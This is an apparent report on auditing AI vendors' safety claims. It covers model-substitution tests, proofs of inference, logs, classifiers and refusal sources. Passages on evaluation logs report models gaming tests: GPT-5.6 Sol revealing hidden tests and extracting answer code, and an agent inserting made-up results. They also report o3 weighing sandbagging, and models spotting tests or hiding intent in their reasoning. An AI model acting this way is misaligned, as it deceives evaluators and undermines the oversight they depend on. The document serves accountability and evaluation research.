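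Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. None affected the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. An auditor who used the API, even with white-box access, would have tested a system without these faults.

Both accounts report effects on quality but none on safety. But misrouting or a new line in the system prompt could change what a model refuses just as easily, and engineers with full access missed these faults.

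Intentionally routing prompts to another model can also distort results, as happened in July 2026 when Fable 5's new classifier diverted hard tasks. Saxton (2026), in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card*, reports that Fable 5's score on one debugging benchmark fell from 86.2 to 25.9, mostly because nine of the twelve tasks went to the other model and the benchmark gave each of those a zero. An auditor should therefore record which model answered each prompt, if the vendor discloses it.

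### Comparing two endpoints

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that answers can vary even at the setting that should remove the randomness. Because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, the auditor has to compare many answers from each endpoint, in three steps.

1. **Sample.** The auditor sends the same fixed prompts to both endpoints several times, with the same settings and over the same period.
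2. **Measure the distance.** A simple measure of similarity between two answers is the share of positions at which their characters match. The auditor averages this over pairs of answers to the same prompt, and calculates: distance = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B). If both endpoints run the same system, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. If the averages are 0.60 within each endpoint and 0.50 between them, the distance is 0.20.
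3. **Compare it with chance.** The auditor shuffles the labels, so that each answer counts as A's or B's at random, and recalculates the distance. After 1,000 shuffles, a real distance larger than 950 of the shuffled ones is significant at the usual 5% level.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) developed this approach for commercial APIs. It tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's published weights. The test does not identify the cause, which could be compression, a bug or a different setting.

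#### How large a change the test can detect

The same logic applies to a single rate, such as the share of prompts that the system refuses. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 probe prompts to the test endpoint and 1,000 to the public one, and the refusal rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. With *p̄* as their average and *n* as the number of prompts on each side, the usual test statistic is

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*)

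A *z* value beyond about 1.96 in either direction would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If refusals rise from 5% to 8%, *z* is about 2.7, and the auditor can conclude that the systems differ. A rise from 5% to 6% gives a *z* of about 1, which could easily arise by chance. The auditor would need roughly 8,000 prompts on each side for an 80% chance of detecting that smaller rise.

Suppose an auditor is checking the claim that "our assistant blocks 99% of harmful requests" and sends 1,000 harmful requests to both the test endpoint and the public one. If the test endpoint blocks 99% and the public one blocks 98%, twice as many harmful requests succeed on the public one. But *z* is only about 1.8, so the auditor could not rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

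An auditor who doesn't check whether differences in scores could be due to chance will see changes in the model that are not there. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran the same 150 maths problems ten times on one unchanged model. Accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 22% of the pairs of runs differed by at least 3 percentage points. A test that compared the runs problem by problem correctly found no change in any pair.

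### Substitution of a few requests

Detecting a substitution is harder when a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of queries an auditor needs. If a share *ε* of requests goes to the substitute and a share *q* of the substitute's answers contains a recognisable sign, the auditor needs about ln(1/*δ*)/(*εq*) queries to keep the chance of missing every sign down to *δ*. With 10% substitution, a sign in one in five of the substitute's answers and a 5% chance of missing every sign, the auditor needs about 150 queries. With 1% substitution, the number rises to about 1,500. It is higher still if the advertised model's answers sometimes contain the same sign. The paper also found that the right prompts could detect a drop from 16-bit to 4-bit weights, but which prompts worked depended on the model.

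Answers can also differ when the vendor is serving the claimed model, because a default system prompt or a higher temperature (more randomness in the choice of tokens) changes them. *API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes changed settings from a substitute model by measuring how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. Changed settings shift the whole batch of answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stay unusual at every temperature. Across 26 endpoints serving the claimed model, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of catching it in 13 of 16 experimental setups. The claimed models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, were open. For a closed model, the auditor would need the vendor to supply the token probabilities.

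A provider that expects such a test can also try to defeat it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites earlier research in which providers escaped detection by compressing the model, substituting another model at random, or recognising benchmark prompts and treating them differently. Models from the same family may differ only slightly, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that a provider can hide the difference by prompting the model or editing its output.

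These tests are therefore more useful for detecting a mismatch than for ruling one out. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from the official model's. The paper cautions that passing the test does not certify that a reseller is serving the official model unaltered, because the result covers only the sampled answers.

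### Cryptographic proof of which model answered

A vendor could instead prove mathematically which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a research prototype for doing this. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds the vendor to one set of weights. For each answer, it produces a proof that the committed model generated the text. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor, and the proof reveals nothing about the weights.

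The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the costs:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100, a data-centre graphics chip |
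| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking one proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Overhead | 72 to 94 times the chip time of normal serving |

That overhead rules out proving every answer in a popular product, but an audit needs only a sample. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 would take about 26 hours to produce proofs for 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens. The system produces its proofs in batches after the answers exist (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), so an auditor could wait until the vendor has served the answers before choosing which ones it must prove.

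#### What FlashProve does not prove

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a competing system, lists several limits of FlashProve. By default, a proof checks only one token, the most probable next token after a stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check the random choice of tokens, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes as a proof of the shorter reply.

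FlashProve proves the behaviour of an integer version of the model, which replaces the usual floating-point arithmetic with exact whole-number steps. Solberg reports that this version's most probable token differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Song argues that an honest vendor running the ordinary version would therefore sometimes be unable to produce a proof. FlashProve's team also wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol, but according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match.

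Even a perfect proof of this kind would cover only the weights, not a separate safety classifier. If classifiers do most of the blocking behind the 99% claim, the vendor could weaken them and every proof would still pass. To show that the auditor tested the same weights customers use, the vendor would also have to prove the auditor's test answers against the same commitment.

#### Alternatives

Solberg's Sable proves the whole reply, including the random choices and the stopping point, for about 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request on a model with 32 billion parameters. But its proofs leak information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so for now it suits only open models. Song's FlashProve-Next works with the ordinary floating-point model and commits the vendor to its hidden prompts and sampling rule as well as its weights. It saves time by checking only random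 samples of the computation, so at the default settings a vendor could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass.

With trusted hardware, a chip signs a statement about the software it ran. This takes much less computation than a proof, but Song points out that the auditor then has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware.

An auditor who can run the vendor's model has another low-overhead option. *TOPLOC* (Ong and Ferrante) describes a fingerprint of the model's activations that takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor could send requests through an ordinary customer account, get the fingerprints from the vendor, and recompute them on the model under test. The comparison gives statistical evidence instead of a mathematical guarantee, and the auditor needs the hidden prompts as well as the weights. Still, for an audit with deep access, it looks more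 practical than FlashProve today.

### Records that settle identity

Most audits will have to rely on ordinary records. The audit report should give the exact snapshot name (never an alias), the testing dates, and the endpoint. These details are not enough on their own, because faults in 2025 and 2026 changed what customers got while the model names stayed the same.

A configuration hash covers more. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing any character in the file changes the hash. The vendor would list the weights, number formats, system prompt, sampling settings, classifier versions and thresholds in one file, and the auditor would inspect the file and record its hash. If the vendor then attached the current hash to every answer, customers could see whether the audited configuration was still running, without learning what was in it. A separate hash for each group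 of servers could have exposed the misrouting in August 2025. But the vendor produces the hash, and a dishonest vendor could attach the old one to answers from a new system, so the auditor still needs the statistical tests.

An auditor can use a dated change log to see what changed and which tests to repeat. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) is a public incident log with timed entries up to the resolution on 17 September, but an incident log starts too late, after someone has noticed a problem. A useful log also has to include changes that seem routine, as the traffic change of 29 August did when engineers made it.

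The auditor also needs to know how long the old snapshot will stay available. Once the vendor withdraws it, nobody can rerun a disputed test or compare the old and new systems on new prompts. An auditor who stored the old system's answers to a fixed set of prompts can still compare them with later answers to the same prompts, but can't test anything those prompts didn't cover. Keeping an old model running for the public requires expensive chips. Storing its weights and configuration costs far less, so a vendor could archive both and agree to reload them if someone challenges the audit.

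## Raw logs an auditor needs

An auditor with an archived snapshot can rerun a disputed test, but needs logs to see what happened the first time. Logs are stored records of a system's inputs, actions and outputs. Evaluation logs record tests whose prompts the tester chose, so the auditor knows what each prompt should elicit, and they rarely contain private information. Production logs show what people ask for in real use and how the deployed system responds, but they contain a lot of users' private information.

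A vendor's claim that "our assistant blocks 99% of harmful requests" could be based on evaluation logs or production logs. If the figure comes from a test set, an auditor can use the evaluation logs to check whether the vendor counted correctly. The auditor needs production logs to check whether the system also blocks 99% of the harmful requests that its users send.

### What a usable record contains

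*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines logs to include inputs, outputs, tool results and details such as timestamps and error codes. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, adds that evaluators should keep the grader's logs as well as the tested model's. The table lists the fields an auditor needs, with one invented record from a test of the 99% claim.

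| Field | Invented record | Error the field can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | assistant-2026-09-14 | The vendor tested a different version from the one it sells |
| Time | 3 October 2026, 14:02 UTC | The test came before a change to the filters, or during a fault |
| System prompt | Consumer app, version 41, full text attached | The test used stricter instructions than customers get |
| Full input | A question about which cleaners give off poison gas when mixed, with a request to look up amounts | The wording was milder than the vendor's description, or earlier turns are missing |
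| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, medium effort, attempt 3 of 10 | The vendor reported only its best attempts |
| Raw chain of thought | "The search failed. Without it I can't give amounts, so I'll apologise and stop." | The model did the right thing for the wrong reason |
| Tool calls and results | Web search; "error 429: too many requests" | A technical failure looks like a refusal |
| Classifier decisions | Input 0.31, output 0.02; both block at 0.80 | The vendor credits a filter that did nothing |
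| Final output | "Sorry, I can't help with that right now." | The grader misread the answer |
| Grader verdict | "Blocked", with the grader's instructions and explanation | The grader applied the wrong definition |

The grader counted this record as a success, so it would help the vendor reach 99%. But both classifiers let the request through, and the model stopped only because a search failed. Someone who sent the same question a minute later might have got the answer. An auditor who saw only the final output and the verdict would have had no reason to doubt either.

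Some log fields matter because they record what the model saw. AgentHarm tests whether agents, which are models that work through a task in repeated steps using tools, will carry out harmful tasks. Its error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", from which the model could tell that it was in a test. Dubois and colleagues report that researchers discovered this only later. An agent's instructions may come partly from the test, partly from the software around the model and partly from the vendor, so an auditor who has only the test's instructions may not know what the agent was responding to.

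### Scores that change when someone reads the transcripts

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol whose result depended on how METR's staff treated cheating. The evaluation estimates a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

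| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may mark down a model that could have solved the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and counting them as successes credits the model with skills it did not show. Undetected cheating counts as success in all three rows. An auditor who received only a list of passes and failures would have calculated the highest figure, because the list would not show which attempts involved cheating.

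Earlier models took shortcuts too. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), for a total of 21,730 runs, and published the logs. In eight cases, an agent doing web research came across the official answer, either in a public copy of the benchmark's data or in a paper. At least two of those agents noticed the answer and carried on without using it, so a log entry showing that an agent opened the answer page does not prove that it cheated. On another benchmark, which asked agents to reproduce published research by running its code, one agent ran into errors and then edited the script to insert numbers it had made up.

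The logs also exposed a fault in the researchers' own setup. For an airline customer-service benchmark, they had used an agent from the benchmark's official code, which came with a file of worked examples. That file contained questions from the test. The researchers removed the agent's results from the leaderboard, after having spent about $1,000 on the runs.

#### Scores that are too low

Faulty capability tests can also make a model look less capable than it is. On three of the benchmarks, agents had met an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that when an agent reaches a provider's rate limit and does not report the error, the test records a wrong answer. In a test of safeguards, as in the invented record, the same kind of error makes the product look safer.

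Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues revisited the airline benchmark with 13 models and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, 2026). In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Excluding all 25 raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

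The team had started with tasks that almost every agent failed. Dropping such tasks would raise the average even if nothing were wrong with them, so the new figure depends on the team's judgement that the faults were real. That judgement is fairly convincing because the team checked each task by hand and later learned that another group had independently found many of the same problems.

#### Equal scores, different risks

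In the airline logs, an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. Its pass-or-fail score would be the same as that of an agent that politely gave up. Kirgis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often when simulated customers kept pushing for an exception to the rules.

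Kirgis and colleagues doubt that test designers can foresee every shortcut, particularly as tasks get longer, though they accept that a perfectly built test might not need log analysis. The GPT-5.6 Sol results support their doubt, since the model found ways around METR's tasks despite METR's years of experience in designing them.

### Software that reads logs

An auditor can read a few hundred transcripts closely, but a vendor may hold millions. A scanner is a program that searches logs for a pattern, either by matching keywords or by asking a language model a question about each transcript. Dubois and colleagues used an open-source tool called Inspect Scout, and both studies of the airline benchmark used Docent, which Transluce built.

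Dubois and colleagues investigated why some models had done unexpectedly badly on hacking exercises. They suspected refusals, so they first searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few cases this way, but the models also refused in many other ways. The team then used a language model to sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. When they checked the results, they noticed models that abandoned a task by claiming it was impossible, and they widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this.

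The table shows how often such scanners agreed with people. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain the behaviour, and recall is the share that the scanner flags out of all transcripts containing the behaviour. F1 combines the two, and a perfect scanner scores 1.

| Behaviour | Source | Transcripts checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a task | Dubois and colleagues | 400 | F1 of 0.998 |
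| Breaking instructions, web research | Kapoor and colleagues | 49 | Precision 0.87 |
| Breaking instructions, airline service | Kapoor and colleagues | 36 | Precision 0.94 |
| Checking its own results, research code | Kapoor and colleagues | 31 | Precision 1.00 |

The last three results do not show how many cases the scanner missed. Kapoor and colleagues measured only precision, because confirming a flag in a long transcript is much easier than confirming that nothing is there. The samples were also small, so even with 31 correct flags out of 31, the true error rate among flags could be as high as about 9%. The refusal scanner did better, but a refusal is relatively easy to recognise. Dubois and colleagues say it is still an open question how quickly scanners lose accuracy on longer transcripts. They also note that scanners sometimes report things that are not in the transcript, and may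 favour text from models similar to themselves. An auditor should therefore make the scanner cite the lines it relies on, and should not scan with only the vendor's own model.

A scanner that does well on test transcripts can produce mostly false alarms on production logs, where the behaviour is much rarer. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful answer, and a scanner catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 990 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 9% of its flags would be correct. The auditor could use the flags to choose which conversations to read, but not to calculate a failure rate.

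### Why a summary of the reasoning is weaker evidence

Vendors commonly show users only a summary of a model's reasoning. Suppose the raw reasoning for one test is "This looks like a safety test, so I should refuse. A real user would probably get the general method." The summary might be "Considered the request and decided to decline," which is accurate but omits that the model suspected a test and would probably have answered a real user differently. An auditor who searches a thousand such summaries for signs that the model recognised the test, and finds none, cannot tell whether the raw reasoning never mentioned it or it was left out of the summaries. The vendor also writes the instructions for the summaries and can change them.

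Raw reasoning logs can reveal differences between models that give identical answers. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered doing badly on a test of its abilities and then gave an honest answer. A model that had never considered doing badly would have given the same answer. An agent's reasoning may also reveal a plan before the agent acts on it.

Vendors have several reasons to hide a model's raw chain of thought. A competitor could train its own model on the text to copy an expensive ability. The text may contain dangerous details that the model leaves out of its answer. It may also embarrass the vendor, which would then be tempted to train the model to reason more presentably. That training would make the reasoning less reliable as evidence for everyone, including the vendor. METR praises OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, because doing so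 would pressure the model to conceal its intentions.

These are good reasons not to publish the raw text, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI gave METR the raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol through an API.

Even raw reasoning leaves out some of what the model computed. The International Network warns that a model may be aware of a test without saying so. Reasoning that reveals misbehavior is therefore stronger evidence than reasoning that appears innocent. METR similarly notes that if future models show far fewer bad tendencies, one explanation would be that they have learned to evade detection.

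### Records of real use

Production logs may no longer exist by the time an auditor asks for them. Suppose a vendor deletes conversations after 30 days and publishes its 99% claim in September. An auditor who arrives in December can't check the conversations behind the claim. If its privacy terms allow, the vendor could avoid this by saving a random sample of those conversations when it publishes the claim and deleting it only after the audit.

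Keeping logs longer reduces users' privacy. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger argues that a company should not keep data longer than it needs. Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the vendor does not store their prompts and answers after processing them. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, some companies saw this as a possible breach of contract, according to The Decoder.

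For zero-retention customers, the auditor may still get counts of requests and classifier decisions, if the contract lets the vendor keep them. The auditor can also ask a customer for its own copies. Otherwise the audit report should say what share of traffic left no record, because a finding based on consumers' chats may not hold for a hospital or a bank.

#### De-identification and aggregate analysis

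De-identification removes names, addresses and other details that point to a person. It is rarely complete, because someone who mentions an unusual illness and a small employer may be recognisable without a name. Removing more text protects people better but destroys evidence. If every chemical name is blanked out, for example, an auditor can't judge whether an answer about chemicals was dangerous. Auditors can reduce the need to remove so much by reading the logs on the vendor's premises and taking away only notes and counts.

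In aggregate analysis, the vendor runs an agreed scanner over the logs and gives the auditor only totals, such as the number of harmful requests per month and the share that got an answer. This can cover every conversation instead of a sample, and totals for large groups reveal little about any one person. But the auditor can't see the scanner's mistakes. The totals would be badly wrong with the scanner described above, which flags ten innocent conversations for every harmful one. The vendor should therefore let the auditor read small random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations to estimate how often the scanner flags innocent ones and misses harmful ones, and correct the totals.

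### The order to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations followed. They demanded production logs to find out how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. They first asked for 120 million conversations and later agreed to 20 million, a small fraction of the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

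Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the sample as a random selection from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Business, as well as API customers, so despite its size it can't show what happened in those products.

On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. OpenAI had offered to search the conversations itself and produce only those that involved the plaintiffs' work. In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, it objected that courts do not let people who sue Google dig through the private emails of millions of Gmail users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that, in Wang's view, OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given the de-identification and a protective order, which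 limits who may see the material and how they may use it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026 and also rejected the privacy objection (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

The dispute then moved to whether the logs were complete and genuine. In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for what they called obstruction. According to O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, a lawyer for several of the newspapers said that the company had misrepresented for two years its ability to search its logs and training data. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, gives further allegations:

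- Before the lawsuit, OpenAI had already collected about 78 million de-identified conversations and used them internally to assess copyright infringement.
- The sample that it supplied had so many redactions that it was unusable.
- OpenAI replaced millions of the logs in the requested sample, and deleted billions of ChatGPT's outputs after the lawsuit began.

OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' account. In August, it replied that they were looking for a way around proving their case and that it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on the process, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 the two sides were still waiting for a ruling on the central question, whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair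 use, an exception to copyright.

A vendor that offers to pick out the "relevant" logs for an auditor is making the same offer that Wang rejected, though an audit is usually less hostile than a lawsuit. Even an honest vendor can miss logs the auditor needs, because it will look for the failures it already knows about.

### Random samples, complete counts and proof against changes

Suppose the vendor behind the 99% claim handled 100,000 conversations in a month. It blocked 990 harmful requests and learned from complaints that 10 others got through, so it reports 99%. The auditor draws 10,000 conversations at random from the 99,010 that the system did not block and finds 5 harmful answers. At that rate, there would have been about 50 in the whole month, for a block rate of 990/(990 + 50), or about 95%. Five cases are not many, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 98%,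 but 99% looks unlikely. The auditor could not have found this from the blocked conversations alone.

Random sampling works only if the auditor draws from the complete set. The auditor therefore needs a count of all requests, including those whose text the vendor has deleted. The auditor should compare this count with a figure from a different department, such as the request total in the billing system. For evaluation logs, the vendor can number every run in order, including the ones it abandons. If the numbers reach 5,000 and the vendor supplies 2,000 transcripts, the auditor knows to ask for the other 3,000.

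The vendor might reply that those were trial runs. The International Network recommends labelling each run as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. The label is much more useful if the vendor applies it before seeing the result, since it could otherwise relabel a disappointing final test as a debugging run.

The auditor also has to know that nobody has edited the records. A hash chain makes later changes visible:

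1. The vendor calculates a hash of each record, then combines it with the chain so far: *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *H*(record *i*)), where *H* is the hash function.
2. Every day, it sends the newest value of *h* to the auditor, who stores it.
3. At the audit, the vendor supplies the full list of record hashes, and the auditor recalculates the chain to confirm that it ends in the stored value.
4. The auditor picks records at random, reads them and checks that each one matches its hash.

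If the vendor changes a record after sending its hash, the record will no longer match the hash. If the vendor has altered 1% of the records, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered record. For 20 million conversations, the hashes would take up about 640 MB at the common length of 32 bytes each, which an ordinary laptop can handle. The vendor can also delete a conversation when its retention period ends and keep only the hash, so the count stays complete. In the ChatGPT case, a dated hash of the agreed sample would have made it easy to check whether anyone later replaced logs in it.

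A hash chain can't reveal records that the vendor falsified or left out before calculating the hash. To test for omissions, the auditor can send requests from undisclosed customer accounts and look for them in the logs later. If the vendor's system leaves out 2% of conversations at random, an auditor who sends 200 requests has about a 98% chance of finding at least one missing. A vendor that left out only conversations with harmful answers would still pass, unless some of the auditor's requests had produced such answers.

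## Refusals and the explanations an auditor needs

In the invented test record above, the assistant apologised because a web search had failed, and the grader counted the apology as a successful block. An auditor has to find out which part of the system produced each refusal, because two customers can use the same model with different filters, instructions and account rules.

### Sources of a refusal

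| Source | What happens | A test that can identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Account rules | The vendor has restricted the account | A harmless request from the same account also fails |
| Input classifier | A filter stops the prompt before the model runs | The refusal disappears when the vendor switches off the filter |
| Router | The prompt goes to another model, which declines | The response or the log identifies a different model |
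| System prompt | An instruction, such as "discuss only orders", rules out the topic | The refusal disappears without that instruction |
| Model's training | The model writes the refusal itself | The refusal remains with no filters and no system prompt |
| Output classifier | A filter withholds an answer that the model has written | The stored draft contains an answer |
| Inability | The model lacks the knowledge, or a tool has failed | The tool log shows an error, or a helpful-only version fails too |

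Account rules can distort a whole test. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke access to a model when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, and later requests return an error. If a customer does not label its individual users, the whole organisation can lose access. An auditor who sends 1,000 hacking prompts might therefore lose access after the first 300 and record the errors from the other 700 as blocks. The block rate would be 70% even if the model had answered all 300 prompts it received. The auditor could detect the suspension by sending a harmless request after every 20 prompts or so.

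A classifier may also flag text that the auditor did not write. Anthropic checks everything its model reads, including stored memory, files and search results, so the same question can be allowed in one conversation and blocked in another.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given: ethics, policy, inability or none. They did not test whether models that claimed inability were actually unable. They judged compliance by what a response contained, because a model may announce a refusal and then answer anyway. The models complied fully with 17% of the requests and partially with 4%. In another 2% of cases, an error showed that a safety filter had blocked the request.

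### What the vendors' interfaces return

Users of a chat app may see only a general notice. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells them that such a notice does not by itself mean they broke the rules. Developers get more detail. The table draws on Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*; OpenAI's cybersecurity page and *Safety checks*; Google's *Safety and content filters* for its cloud service and *Safety settings* for the Gemini API; and Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* for the older version of its developer portal.

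| Interface | What a blocked request returns | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stop reason "refusal", one of five categories such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation | How close the decision was; category and explanation can both be empty |
| OpenAI | An error such as "cyber_policy" or "identifier blocked" | The score and the threshold |
| Google Cloud | A reason for blocking the prompt or the answer; for a blocked answer, probability and severity scores for four kinds of harm | What the filter would have scored when it is off, which is the default for recent models |
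| Gemini API | An error code such as "safety" and a message | Whether the filter stopped the prompt or the answer |
| Microsoft | A severity level and a "filtered" flag for each category, separately for prompt and answer | The numeric score behind each level |

For OpenAI customers with zero-retention contracts, the error code "cyber_policy" can mean either that a classifier flagged the request or that the customer has lost access. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* says developers can request moderation scores along with an answer, but these scores come from a general moderation service and may not match the classifier that caused the error.

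Refusals that the model writes itself are harder to count. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, they arrive as ordinary text, without the special stop reason. An auditor who counts only stop reasons will miss them, but searching only for apologies will miss blocks that return no text. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, reported that Microsoft's service refused requests about medical appointments and a job portal even with the filters at their lowest setting. In a similar, earlier case with the filters off, Jha (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, attributed the refusal to the model itself. When a filter does block a prompt, its labels may not show why. GDB (2024), in *Getting useful content filtering result for troubleshooting in Azure OpenAI*, described a blocked prompt for which every category came back as "safe".

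#### Requests that another model answers

With Anthropic's fallback option, a second model can answer a request that the first model's classifier blocked. The response identifies the model that answered and marks the point of the handoff. But for about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send further turns of the conversation straight to the second model without that mark. Auditors should therefore read the model field in every response, because relying on the mark would lead them to attribute those answers to the wrong model.

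If a classifier flags a harmful request and a fallback model then answers it, the user still gets the answer even though the classifier worked. In the 99% claim, "blocked" should therefore mean that no harmful answer reached the user.

A classifier can also stop an answer partway through. A customer who receives text as the model writes it will already have the first part. Anthropic tells developers to discard such fragments, but an auditor should keep them because they can show that the model had begun to comply. If the customer waits for the complete response and a fallback model takes over, the fragment does not appear.

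### The 900 blocks and the 90 refusals

Suppose the vendor's 99% claim comes from a test with 1,000 harmful prompts. An input classifier stopped 900 of them before the model ran. The model declined 90 of the other 100 and answered 10. If *c* is the share that the classifier stops and *r* is the share of the rest that the model declines, then

block rate = *c* + (1 − *c*)*r* = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

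The claim is correct for the whole system. The model declined 90% of the 100 prompts it received. With a sample that small, the true rate for prompts of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. The test did not measure the model's behaviour on the other 900 prompts.

A customer who uses the model without the classifier needs that missing figure. If the model would decline a share *u* of the 900, its block rate alone is (90 + 900*u*)/1,000, which can be anything from 9% to 99%. If *u* were 90%, the same as for the 100 prompts that reached the model, there would be 100 harmful answers instead of 10. But *u* may differ, because the classifier had missed those 100 prompts and so they weren't a random sample. The model might do better on the 900 if the 100 were unusually well disguised, or much worse if the classifier mainly covers weapons and the vendor has relied on it for those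 prompts.

Some customers are in this position. Google leaves the Gemini API's adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but it always blocks some content, such as material that endangers children. According to an early-2025 version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, approved customers could turn off the filters for OpenAI's models.

Microsoft also offered those customers an "annotate only" setting, in which the filter labels content but does not block it. This would suit an auditor well, because a single run gives both the filter's verdict and the model's response to every prompt. Google has a similar restricted setting that returns scores without blocking. In the earlier example, switching off the classifiers raised the number of harmful answers from 10 to 300. Combined with the figures here, that gives a complete breakdown:

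| | Model declines | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the prompt | 610 | 290 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 90 | 10 |

The classifier alone would block 90%, the model alone 70%, and the two together 99%.

An output classifier would leave better evidence because it acts after the model has written some text. If the vendor keeps the withheld text, the auditor can grade it without rerunning the test.

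### The model's own reason

An auditor can ask the model why it refused, but if an input classifier stopped the request, the model never processed it and its answer would be a guess. Even if the model wrote the refusal, its stated reason might not be what caused it to refuse. Li and colleagues found that most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, such as calling the request harmful or illegal, but models would have learned to write such justifications from examples of refusals.

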